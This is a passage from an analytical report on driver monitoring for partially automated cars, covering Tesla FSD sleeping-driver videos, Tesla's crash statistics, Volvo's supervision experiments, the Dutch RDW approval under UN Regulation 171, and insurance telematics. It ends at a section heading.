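In September 2026 NBC News reported finding 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the Transportation Secretary about the videos. According to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), he also wrote that some drivers had told NBC they had defeated the camera monitor.

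The letter also raises messages Tesla had reportedly begun to show when a car detected a tired driver, including "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". A year earlier, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had written to Tesla objecting that this feature promoted FSD to drivers who might be incapable of continuous supervision, contrary to Tesla's own manuals. Topka also cited statements from August 2025 in which Tesla or its representatives promised fewer "nags" and an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention", and asked the company to reconcile them with the manuals.

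Tesla says FSD requires the driver's supervision, but a tired driver who accepts the suggestion to use it and then falls asleep leaves it unsupervised. Tesla could argue that a tired driver who cannot stop at once is safer with help staying in the lane than without it, but that argument relies on the car's driving ability rather than the driver's supervision. Fewer prompts to touch the wheel might be reasonable if a good camera has replaced a sensor that gave so many false alarms.

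Krishnamoorthi asked NHTSA to say by 30 September 2026 whether the videos indicated a systemic problem, how many crashes since January 2024 had involved inattention or drowsiness, how well the cabin camera worked, and what findings would lead the agency to treat the monitor as a defect. Tesla, NHTSA and the Transportation Department did not immediately respond to Reuters when the letter came out. No answer to Krishnamoorthi or reply from Tesla to Topka appears to be public.

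Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, reports that in November 2026 police in Ottawa stopped a Tesla driver whose eyes were closed and whose hands were off the wheel. The driver was charged with an offence that carries a penalty of 490 Canadian dollars.

If the videos are genuine, they show that drivers can sleep in a moving Tesla for at least the length of the clip without the monitor preventing it. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows what share of these episodes are filmed and posted online. If the share is one in 100, 17 videos imply 1,700 episodes; if it is one in 100,000, they imply 1.7 million. An increase in videos from one year to the next might reflect more sleeping, more miles driven with FSD, or more people looking for sleeping Tesla drivers to film.

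Tesla is in a much better position to estimate the rate. It would need the hours that drivers spent with each system on, the number of times the monitor detected closed eyes or drowsiness in those hours, and the share of the time in which the camera had no usable view of the driver. It would also need to know how often the monitor is wrong. Let *p* be the share of minutes in which the driver is asleep, *s* the share of those minutes that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of waking minutes that it flags by mistake. The share of all minutes flagged is then

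*q = ps + (1 − p)f*, which gives *p = (q − f) / (s − f)*.

Suppose the monitor flags 0.5 per cent of all minutes, including 60 per cent of the minutes when drivers are asleep and 0.3 per cent of the minutes when they are awake. Drivers are then asleep for about 0.34 per cent of the time. If the false-alarm rate is instead 0.45 per cent, the estimate falls to about 0.08 per cent. When sleep is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can therefore greatly change the estimate, so a raw count of drowsiness warnings is weak evidence of how often drivers sleep.

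People independent of Tesla could measure *s* and *f* by labeling a random sample of cabin recordings without knowing what the monitor had flagged. The sample would have to be large, because if drivers sleep for one minute in 1,000, then 10,000 random minutes would contain about ten minutes of sleep. Private owners also have a stronger claim to privacy than Uber's employees did, but a sample of only those who agreed to share recordings would probably miss many of the drivers who defeat the monitor.

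### Tesla's safety statistics

The numbers Tesla does publish are about crashes. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, drawing on a Reuters investigation, asked NHTSA to examine them. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) says Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes.

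The senators object that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones. NHTSA's 2024 review found that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police, so a company that compared its own airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would look about 5.6 times safer than average even if its cars were no safer. The distortion in Tesla's comparison would be smaller, because crashes that require towing are a narrower category. Tesla also compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer modern safety features.

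Another objection is that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes control six seconds before the crash, Tesla's method leaves the crash out. But a longer window also attributes to FSD some crashes that drivers caused by themselves after taking control. Publishing the figures for both windows would show how much the choice changes the number of crashes attributed to FSD.

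Tesla's records are also incomplete. The company acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communications equipment can stop data from reaching it, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had received no automatic notice of. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes an audit the agency opened that year because many of Tesla's crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crash. During the visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently. NHTSA thought this could have led to under-reporting.

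Outsiders can check little of this. The senators say Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information. One of Tesla's responses in the visibility investigation has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). NHTSA is also partly responsible, because it does not require manufacturers to report how many miles their cars travel, and outsiders cannot calculate crash rates without that mileage. The senators want NHTSA to collect it.

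Even complete crash figures would measure the car and the driver together, so a fall in crashes or a clean record might reflect better software rather than closer supervision. A fall in crashes could still be a real safety gain, and Tesla could fairly say so.

### What an event log can settle

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software, FSD, was on, according to *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026). Based on that account alone, it looked as if FSD had failed and the driver supervising it had not corrected it.

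According to preliminary findings from the car's data in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had turned FSD on but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The driver's statement was therefore accurate but omitted the most important fact, that the driver had overridden FSD. The case also supports the point, in Tesla's favour, that a count of crashes with FSD on can include some in which the driver, not the software, made the car speed up.

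An event log is strong evidence of which system was on, who was controlling the speed, what warnings the car gave and when the driver braked or steered, but much weaker evidence of the driver's state of mind. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out. The pedal reading does not show whether he had, because a foot can press a pedal deliberately, by mistake or during a medical emergency. Investigators would need other evidence, such as medical records or footage of the driver's face.

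## Volvo's test-track experiments: drivers who watched and still crashed

A camera can catch a driver who looks away, as the operator in Tempe did, but it is less help with one who watches the road, sees a hazard and still doesn't act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments at Volvo Cars that produced this kind of failure. Each of 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable self-driving car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car in front then pulled aside to reveal an object in the lane, and the driver's own car carried on towards it. Of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments, 21 crashed into the object while looking at it.

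### The drive and the object

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues re-examined the videos of those 76 drives in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), which also describes the set-up. The drivers sat in a Volvo XC90 on a rural road at a test track near Gothenburg. A person in the back seat secretly drove the car, which let Volvo study a car that hardly ever made a mistake. A robot-controlled XC90 drove ahead of them at up to 70 km/h, and there was no other traffic.

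Volvo told the drivers to supervise continuously, as they would in normal driving, and to steer or brake whenever necessary. The 16 drivers in the second experiment read this in written instructions, while the 60 in the third had more detailed classroom training. The instructions stressed the system's limits and gave examples of things it could not handle, including objects in the lane, which the drivers would later encounter in the test.

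A test leader in the back seat watched each driver's eyes on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road. The first reminder was a message on the instrument display, and drivers who ignored it got a more insistent one, for example a message with a sound. Half the drivers in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They got a message if they let go for more than five seconds, and a sound was added after ten.

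The object was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see it as they came over a crest, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid it again until that car swerved out of the lane, when the drivers were about three seconds, or 60 metres, from the object. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

### Who crashed

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where Volvo required it, their hands on the wheel. All but one of the 76 drivers watched the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, none braked, ten never began to steer, and seven never touched the wheel.

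| Drivers who crashed | Inflatable car | Garbage bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on wheel required | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Hands on wheel not required | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 (26%) |

Nine drivers crashed despite being required to keep their hands on the wheel, so Pipkorn and colleagues are clearly right that the requirement is not enough to prevent these crashes. They also found that it did not make drivers steer earlier. But the sample is too small to show that the requirement has no effect on crashes. The 95 per cent interval for its effect on the crash rate runs from a reduction of about 17 percentage points to an increase of about 25. Keeping hands on the wheel might also help in other situations, such as when the car drifts out of its lane, and might stop drivers from picking up a phone.

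### Waiting for the car to act

Victor and colleagues think the drivers who crashed saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. In interviews, 95 per cent of those drivers said they expected the automation to act, and 77 per cent said they realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act themselves. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the automation to handle the conflict, and none were among the 26 who reported low trust.

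However, the drivers gave those answers after the event. Those who had just hit the object had a reason to say they were relying on the car, and those who had just swerved around it had learned that the car wasn't going to help. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not as proof that trust caused the crashes.

The videos suggest that the drivers took in the object, rather than looking at it with their minds elsewhere. Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, notes that all but one visibly reacted with surprise, for instance by changing expression or craning to see.

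Some drivers may also have hit the object because it looked harmless. Driving over a garbage bag can be more sensible than swerving, and in the third experiment five of the 30 drivers who met the bag never steered. But drivers hit the inflatable car about as often as the bag (8 of 30 against 13 of 46). Only one of the 30 drivers who met the inflatable car never steered, so at least seven of the eight who hit it tried to avoid it but steered too late. This fits the idea that they were waiting for their own car to act.

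The drivers may also have trusted the experiment rather than the car, which is harder to rule out. They were Volvo employees, though none worked on automated driving. They were in a Volvo on a closed track with a test leader behind them, and may have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt. A driver who assumed this would behave just like one who trusted the automation, and might well give the same answers in an interview.

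Another study offers some independent support for the Volvo researchers' explanation. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested 96 people from around Blacksburg, Virginia. For some of them, the car ahead moved aside to expose a slow vehicle. Several drivers who were looking ahead did not brake, and said they wanted to "see what the car would do". These drivers had less reason to be loyal to the carmaker, but they too were on a test track, with a safety driver in the back. Waiting was also more reasonable for them, because their car's working cruise control could slow for traffic.

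The manoeuvre may also have been difficult in itself. It was possible, since 55 drivers managed it, but none of the 76 faced the object while driving manually. Some manual drivers might have crashed too, so we can't attribute all 21 crashes to the automation.

### Why 28 per cent is not a road crash rate

The 95 per cent interval for 21 crashes among 76 drivers runs from about 19 to 39 per cent. It accounts for chance in which drivers took part, but not for differences between Volvo employees on an empty track and ordinary drivers in traffic.

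Even a precise crash rate from these experiments would only be the chance of a crash after an object has appeared at short notice and the car has failed to respond. Volvo staged this for every driver, so the experiments don't measure how often it happens on the road. If it happened once every 100,000 hours of assisted driving, and drivers reacted as they did on the track, they would crash this way about once every 360,000 hours. If it happened ten times as often, they would crash about once every 36,000 hours.

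### Clues from the preceding half hour

Although almost everyone watched the road at the end, drivers had behaved differently earlier on. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined the whole drive for 54 of the participants and found three patterns that went with a higher risk of crashing:

- looking at the road ahead relatively little;
- keeping the eyes concentrated on the centre of the road;
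- taking a long time to look back at the road after a reminder.

Looking at the road too little was the most common of the three, and 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed did it. So the reminders had not made all the drivers equally attentive, and a record of where they looked could still help predict who would crash.

The second pattern suggests that a monitor's attention score shouldn't simply rise with time spent looking at the road centre. A score that did would be highest for some of the drivers at higher risk, who were perhaps staring ahead rather than searching for hazards.

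Tivesten and colleagues combined measures of all three patterns into an algorithm that was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. They say a car with an eye tracker could run it during the drive and restrict or switch off the automation for drivers who seem insufficiently engaged. That would be more useful than a warning in the last three seconds. But the algorithm was developed on 54 drivers who all faced much the same test, so it may partly reflect the peculiarities of that group and would need testing on new drivers and other hazards. Drivers might also change their habits once their scores had consequences, as the Tesla drivers in the IIHS study did when they learned the timing of the warnings.

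### Newer evidence on looking and acting

A recent simulator study supplies the comparison with manual driving that the Volvo experiments lacked. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, had 48 people drive through a simulated town both manually and with automation that let them take their hands off the wheel. In each drive, two pedestrians stepped into the road and an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. Drivers first looked at these hazards about equally early in both modes, but acted later when the automation was on:

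| Hazard | First action, manual | First action, automated | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

The times are measured from when the potential hazard became real. At the simulated speed of 30 mph, a car travels roughly 9 to 14 metres during the delays. A record of when drivers first looked at each hazard would have shown almost none of this difference.

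Lee and colleagues told participants that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard. If participants believed this, misplaced expectations cannot fully explain why supervisors act late. Some of the delay may have come from moving hands and feet back to the controls. Lee and colleagues also suggest that people who stop steering lose some of the usual coordination between what they see and what they do.

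Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, studied what happens as people get used to a system. In two simulator studies, 45 participants made five 25-minute drives through a city. A gaze monitor warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a stretch, or for a total of ten seconds in any 30. When the automation failed without warning, there were so many critical responses that the researchers called the drivers' behaviour alarming.

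This is less clear-cut than the Volvo result, because a driver could satisfy the monitor without watching closely. If a single long look away had triggered the warning, glancing at the road for a fifth of a second reset it. Drivers also had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach. However, in one of the two studies the system sometimes reached a limit and asked the driver to take over, and this experience helped drivers keep monitoring and intervene better. Russell and colleagues similarly found that drivers kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel more after a surprise event, although their reported trust hardly changed.

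Other researchers have tried to use eye data beyond the direction of gaze. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a Level 3 system, which lets drivers do other things until it asks them to take over. They predicted how quickly drivers would respond from pupil size and the timing of eye movements in the five seconds before the request, along with other factors. Their best model was right 82 per cent of the time on test data, but they had only 108 trials from 27 drivers and held back a fifth of the trials for testing. That is about 18 correct predictions out of 22, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 93 per cent. The model also predicted only how soon a driver pressed a "takeover" button, which is weak evidence of whether they understood the danger or could avoid it.

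A cabin camera may miss other factors that affect whether a driver takes over successfully. *Highly automated driving* (2025) found that working memory was the most important predictor of success, followed by hand–eye coordination and driving experience. Its model did not include where drivers had been looking, so we can't tell from it whether these factors matter more than gaze.

Drivers who aren't watching at all can sometimes do well if the car prompts them to take over early enough. In an experiment described in Pipkorn's thesis, 17 drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove. The car prompted them to take over five or six seconds before the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal roadworks, and all 17 steered through without hitting a cone. This was an easier test than the one with the bag or the inflatable car, because the drivers met the same roadworks three times, once while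 driving manually. Zero failures among 17 drivers is also compatible with a failure rate of almost 20 per cent. Still, a timely prompt makes it clear to drivers that they have to act, which many of those who crashed in the earlier experiments said they had not realised in time.

### What a perfect attention score is worth

Suppose a company uses accurate camera data to show a regulator that a driver's eyes were on the road for every second of a trip. The regulator can conclude that the driver was in a position to see hazards ahead, and can rule out looking away as the cause of any failure to respond, but can't conclude that the driver would have stepped in. In the Volvo test, such a camera would have recorded nearly all the drivers watching the road throughout the last two seconds, yet only 72 per cent of them avoided the object.

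The score still has some value, because a driver looking at a phone has little chance of avoiding an object that the car gives no warning about. The test cannot show how much worse an inattentive driver would have done, since almost nobody looked away at the end. But incentives to watch the road, the usual answer to moral hazard, would have done little for the drivers who crashed, because they were already watching and needed to know that the car was not going to act.

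A company that claims its drivers can intervene would need evidence of what they do when they see a hazard. It could compare how early the same drivers brake or steer for ordinary hazards with the system on and when driving manually. Attention scores could be perfect in both cases even if drivers respond later with the system on. In the Leeds simulator, drivers looked equally early in both cases but acted a second later with the system on.

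## The Dutch approval of Tesla's system under UN Regulation 171

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks for defects once the cars are on the road. In the EU, a national authority has to grant type approval to a car or component before anyone can sell it, so it can ask about supervision in advance. On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted type approval to the European version of Tesla's FSD Supervised. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. The approval therefore depends partly on RDW's prediction, made before any Dutch owners had used the system, that they would supervise the car.

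### What the car must notice, and how soon

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the rules for systems that continuously steer and control speed while the driver remains in charge. Such a system may operate only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor their attention. It must check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. It judges where the driver is looking from the eyes, or from the head if it can't read the eyes. Looking at the instrument panel does not count as watching the road.

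Above 10 km/h, the car has to react to a driver who keeps looking away within these limits:

| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ask the driver to look at the road | 69 m | 139 m |
| 8 | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 111 m | 222 m |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 181 m | 361 m |
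| 18 | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 250 m | 500 m |

The limits for hands are looser. The car must prompt the driver to put their hands on the wheel after five seconds, or ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road, and must add sound or vibration to the prompt within another ten seconds. On a motorway, a car that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane as it stops. After a second such stop at the latest, the car must prevent the driver from switching the system on again for the rest of the trip.

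Makers may warn sooner, but in a car that only just meets these limits, a driver could look away, miss a hazard as briefly visible as those in many of the Autopilot crashes, and hit it before the car gave any warning. Looking back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds can count as paying attention again, and glances that short reset the monitor in the simulator studies by Nkusi and colleagues. The Regulation requires makers to deal with repeated short glances but leaves the method to them. Its drafters concede that monitors are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement", so the rules would not catch a driver who watches the road and waits for the car to act.

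EU law on ordinary driving is stricter in one respect. Since July 2024, the General Safety Regulation has required new models to sound a warning when a driver travelling at 50 km/h or more looks down for 3.5 seconds, and this was due to extend to all new cars from July 2026. The same law forbids these warning systems from keeping data they don't need or sharing data with third parties. That protects drivers from surveillance by carmakers and insurers, but the warnings therefore leave no record that a regulator could later use as evidence of attention.

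### What Tesla asked RDW to waive

FSD did not comply with the Regulation, even after an amendment that, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), allowed cars to start manoeuvres themselves or skip some hands-on requests. Tesla therefore applied under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require. Tesla's *Article 39*, a public summary of its evidence, lists five requests. Tesla wanted the car to start manoeuvres and skip hands-on requests on motorways, and to do the same on other roads, provided the camera could monitor the driver. It also wanted the car to corner harder and, in some traffic, to exceed the speed limit it had detected.

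Tesla's remaining request, the one most relevant to supervision, was to remove the rule that bars the car from starting a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver to pay attention. There is a reasonable argument for this, because a car that stays in a lane that is ending could be more dangerous than one that moves over. RDW has publicly confirmed that drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but not whether it granted the other requests in full.

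Tesla reports that only 2.5 per cent of the 513 million lane changes FSD made in North America over two months, or about 13 million, came within seven seconds of an attention warning. Tesla reads this as high attentiveness, but the figure counts only the inattention that its monitor caught. Ignoring false alarms, if the monitor catches half of all lapses, drivers were inattentive before 5 per cent of lane changes, and if it catches a tenth, before 25 per cent. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that American owners have defeated the camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. Tesla's figures could count these drivers as attentive.

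Tesla also used the monitor to study where drivers looked before 28,307 lane changes in Europe. With FSD on, drivers made at least one relevant check before about 92 per cent of lane changes in each direction. Without it, they did so before 91 per cent of lane changes to the left and 81 per cent to the right. However, Tesla counts a look at the car's screen as a relevant check, along with looks at the mirrors and side windows. The screen displays what FSD is doing, so drivers using FSD have an extra reason to look at it. A glance at the screen also doesn't reveal a cyclist the car has failed to detect.

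The drivers in that study were also Tesla's own engineering staff. Tesla says it gave regulators another document on demonstration drives by people without such training, with consistent results, but the summary doesn't include it. The evidence on ordinary owners comes from North America, and RDW says the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. Tesla has therefore published almost nothing about how ordinary Europeans supervise the European version.

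### What RDW tested

Popa reports that the assessment took eighteen months and covered 1.6 million kilometres of European driving and more than 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, gives the distance as 1.8 million kilometres. RDW also spent more than 3,000 hours on more than 1,000 test runs of its own, on test tracks and public roads. It checked how Tesla had collected its data, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW therefore did far more than take Tesla's word, and more than American regulators do before a sale.

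Tesla reports no collisions caused by FSD in about a million European test miles, but this is limited evidence that the software is safe. Tesla's own European figures imply that ordinary owners driving their Teslas by hand over the same distance and mix of roads would have about 0.8 minor collisions on average, and so a 45 per cent chance of having none. Tesla's trained drivers were also there to prevent crashes, so the lack of collisions reflects their driving as well as the software's.

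The driver supervising Tesla's system has to intervene regularly. On fixed routes through six European cities, Tesla's safety drivers intervened in 846 of 34,024 tests at traffic lights (about one in 40) and in 191 of 2,707 tests at stop signs (about one in 14). Tesla chose the routes to be difficult, and it classed none of these failures as safety-critical.

The Regulation requires the authority to check "a number of scenarios" to verify that the driver monitor works, but sets no minimum. RDW does not report how many of its test runs concerned the driver, or how often the monitor missed a lapse. In April it nevertheless claimed that strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver-assistance systems. Within a week, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, asked for the evidence in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). By June RDW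 was making the weaker claim that the system was "at least as safe as" the others, and it did not explain the change.

Dutch drivers must also complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch FSD on. This goes beyond the Regulation, whose drafters accept that no authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand the instructions. A quiz can show that drivers knew the rules when they took it, which is useful if drivers wrongly believe the car needs no help, but not that they are still paying attention months later.

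### What Tesla must report afterwards

Approval doesn't end the maker's duties. Tesla must notify RDW as soon as practical of any crash it learns of that injured someone enough to need medical help, or that set off an airbag or similar device, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. It must then investigate whether the system contributed. The Regulation also requires a report at least once a year, which RDW has for now made monthly. It covers:

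- the number of these crashes;
- how many cars have the system and how far they have driven with it;
- how often the car began an emergency stop because the driver did not respond;
- how often the system switched itself off, and why;
- the share of the distance driven with the driver's chosen speed limit above the one the car had detected.

Only the count of emergency stops bears directly on whether drivers pay attention, and it covers only the last stage of the warnings. A fall in that count could mislead RDW, since the drivers Mueller and colleagues studied had fewer lockouts over time even as they became less attentive. RDW and Tesla can agree on additional items, and the number of warnings at each stage would be an obvious one. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposal for further amendments to the Regulation that would strengthen driver monitoring and reporting.

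By June nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD, according to RDW, "without any relevant incidents". RDW doesn't define "relevant". Tesla's North American data show 382 crashes in which airbags or similar devices deployed in 1.9 billion miles of FSD driving. At that rate, one would expect about three in 24 million kilometres, with only a 5 per cent chance of none. Perhaps Dutch roads are safer, the European version is better, or owners were especially careful in the first weeks. But RDW may have left out crashes that it thought the system did not cause, in which case the clean record is weak evidence about whether drivers were watching.

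### One assessment, many countries

An ordinary approval under a UN regulation is valid in every country that applies the regulation. The Dutch approval relies on exemptions, so it is valid only in the Netherlands unless another country chooses to recognise it. According to Popa, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had recognised it by September without doing any tests of their own. Italy endorsed the system in November. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, puts the total at 12 of the EU's 27 countries.

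Approval across the whole EU needs the votes of 15 countries that together have at least 65 per cent of its population. The committee responsible has discussed the application at two meetings without voting. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the next meeting has moved from 1 to 7 and then to 15 December, and that its draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister has backed fast approval. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, because regulators worried about what "Full Self-Driving" would lead drivers to expect. If the EU refuses, the Dutch approval will end six months later.

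Recognizing the Dutch approval saves other countries from repeating eighteen months of work. By Holmström's principle, however, each of the twelve endorsements adds information only if the endorsing country examined something the Dutch did not. Each country also has a reason to leave the work to RDW, since testing is expensive and every country can use the result. More usefully, Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), has been assessing how safe the system is in Finnish conditions, where its cameras might have to work in snow and long periods of darkness.

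Some of the disagreement is about whether a person can supervise such a system at all. ETSC believes that FSD goes beyond the amendments now under discussion. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that the amendments would let cars start manoeuvres while the driver's hands are off the wheel on motorways, but elsewhere only while the driver's hands are on it. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative at a UN meeting on the draft welcomed better driver monitoring but feared that the new features would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving.

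### The confidential file

RDW has kept its assessment confidential since Tesla asked it to in 2024. It says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval, and that the law limits what it can disclose. Under the Regulation, the manufacturer keeps its detailed safety analysis, including how it addresses foreseeable misuse by drivers, and only has to let the authority inspect it, so the analysis never enters RDW's files.

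Some of this secrecy is justified. Competitors could copy Tesla's designs, and drivers who knew exactly how the monitor assesses their gaze could learn to pass its checks without watching the road. Regulators sometimes also argue that firms are more candid in private, but this argument is weaker here because Tesla cannot sell the system without showing RDW what it asks for.

These reasons justify keeping the design secret, but not the results. RDW could publish how many lapses it staged, what share the monitor detected, and whether sunglasses or darkness affected detection, without revealing how the software works. Tesla evidently doesn't regard all test results as trade secrets, because its public summary includes the failures at stop signs. But the summary refers to its driver-monitoring report only as an annex, so outsiders can learn more about how the car handles roundabouts than about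 how well it detects an inattentive driver. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC complains of a lack of convincing data that assisted driving adds to the safety already provided by compulsory features such as automatic emergency braking. RDW may have such data, but nobody else can check it while the file stays closed.

### Two tests with public results

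IIHS, the American insurers' research body, publishes its criteria and ratings. To be rated good, a system has to monitor the driver's eyes and hands, escalate its warnings quickly, and slow the car and lock out a driver who ignores them. It must not work with the seat belt undone or automatic emergency braking switched off, and the driver has to start or confirm every lane change. In the first round, in March 2024, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Autopilot and FSD were both rated poor, though IIHS had tested software that predated Tesla's December 2023 recall. The lane-change criterion would count against the version RDW approved if that version changes lanes without the driver's confirmation, as Tesla requested.

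Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety stars, also tests driver monitoring during ordinary driving. Under its 2026 criteria, cars earn credit for continuously tracking the driver's eyes and head, for recognising drowsiness and long or repeated short glances away from the road, and for being able to stop if the driver becomes unresponsive. Euro NCAP grades assisted driving separately, and a low score for keeping the driver engaged limits the credit a car can earn for driving well. In 2020 the Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for its assistance but only 36 for driver engagement, and was graded "moderate" overall. That result is too old to apply to today's FSD, but the method is well suited to judging supervision because a carmaker can't make up for poor monitoring with better steering.

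IIHS rates the safeguards around partial automation, not how well the car drives, while Euro NCAP's stars combine monitoring with crash protection and many other factors. A good result in one programme therefore doesn't guarantee a good result in the other. A buyer who wants to know about supervision would learn more from the separate scores than from the stars.

### From the test track to daily use

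All of these tests use people who look away on purpose, so they don't measure how often owners look away. If a tester looks away 100 times and the car gives a warning each time, that is good evidence that the monitor works in those conditions, although a monitor that missed 3 per cent of lapses would still pass about one time in 20.

RDW could estimate how often drivers sleep by applying the formula to data from staged tests and Tesla's monthly reports. The tests can supply the monitor's error rates, and Tesla could add to the reports the share of driving time that the monitor flags. The estimate would still be too low if some owners fool the camera in ways the testers did not try.

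Comparing how often owners and trained safety drivers intervene could help show whether owners step in when they should, which warning counts and gaze scores cannot show even if they estimate attention well. If safety drivers intervened at one traffic light in 40 and owners at one in 400, with the same software on the same roads, many owners would probably be letting errors pass. The comparison would be rough, because some interventions are unnecessary and owners may tolerate a clumsy stop that a professional would mark as a failure.

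## Telematics in car insurance: what monitoring changes and what it measures

Car insurers have monitored ordinary drivers for more than two decades. In usage-based insurance, a customer agrees to share telematics (data on braking, speed, mileage and so on), which the insurer uses to set the premium. Insurers can also compare each driver's data with the claims that driver later made, which RDW cannot yet do. Results from these programs help to show how much more careful people become when monitored, and how much insurers can learn about their care from the data.

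### From driving data to a premium

Some insurers collect the data through a device that customers plug into the car, which *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) studies. Others use a phone app, as in *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues, 2024). Tesla, which also sells insurance, uses the car's own sensors (Tesla, *Safety Score*).

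| Method | What it records | Closest measure of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in device | Mileage, time, location, hard braking, rapid acceleration, hard cornering | None |
| Phone app | Speeding, risky manoeuvres, time of day, type of road, phone unlocks | Phone unlocks per kilometre |
| Tesla's sensors | Hard braking, sharp turns, following distance, speeding, late-night driving, seat-belt use, lockouts from Autosteer or FSD | Lockouts after repeated warnings |

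The app gives each trip four scores out of 100 and combines them using weights that the insurer chooses. One of the four is called "attentive driving", but a driver who daydreams for the whole trip with the phone locked would get full marks on it. The devices also don't record why a driver did something, so someone who brakes hard because a child runs into the road gets the same mark as someone who brakes hard because they looked up too late.

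To set a premium, American insurers typically start from a base rate and multiply it by factors for the driver, the car, the location and past claims. A good driving score adds a discount. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies an insurer that gave new customers who volunteered for monitoring an average of 4.6 per cent off their first six months. They then had five months to complete 100 to 150 days of monitored driving. At the first renewal, the average monitored driver got a further 7 per cent off, and the discount continued after the device was removed.

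### Safer drivers or safer driving?

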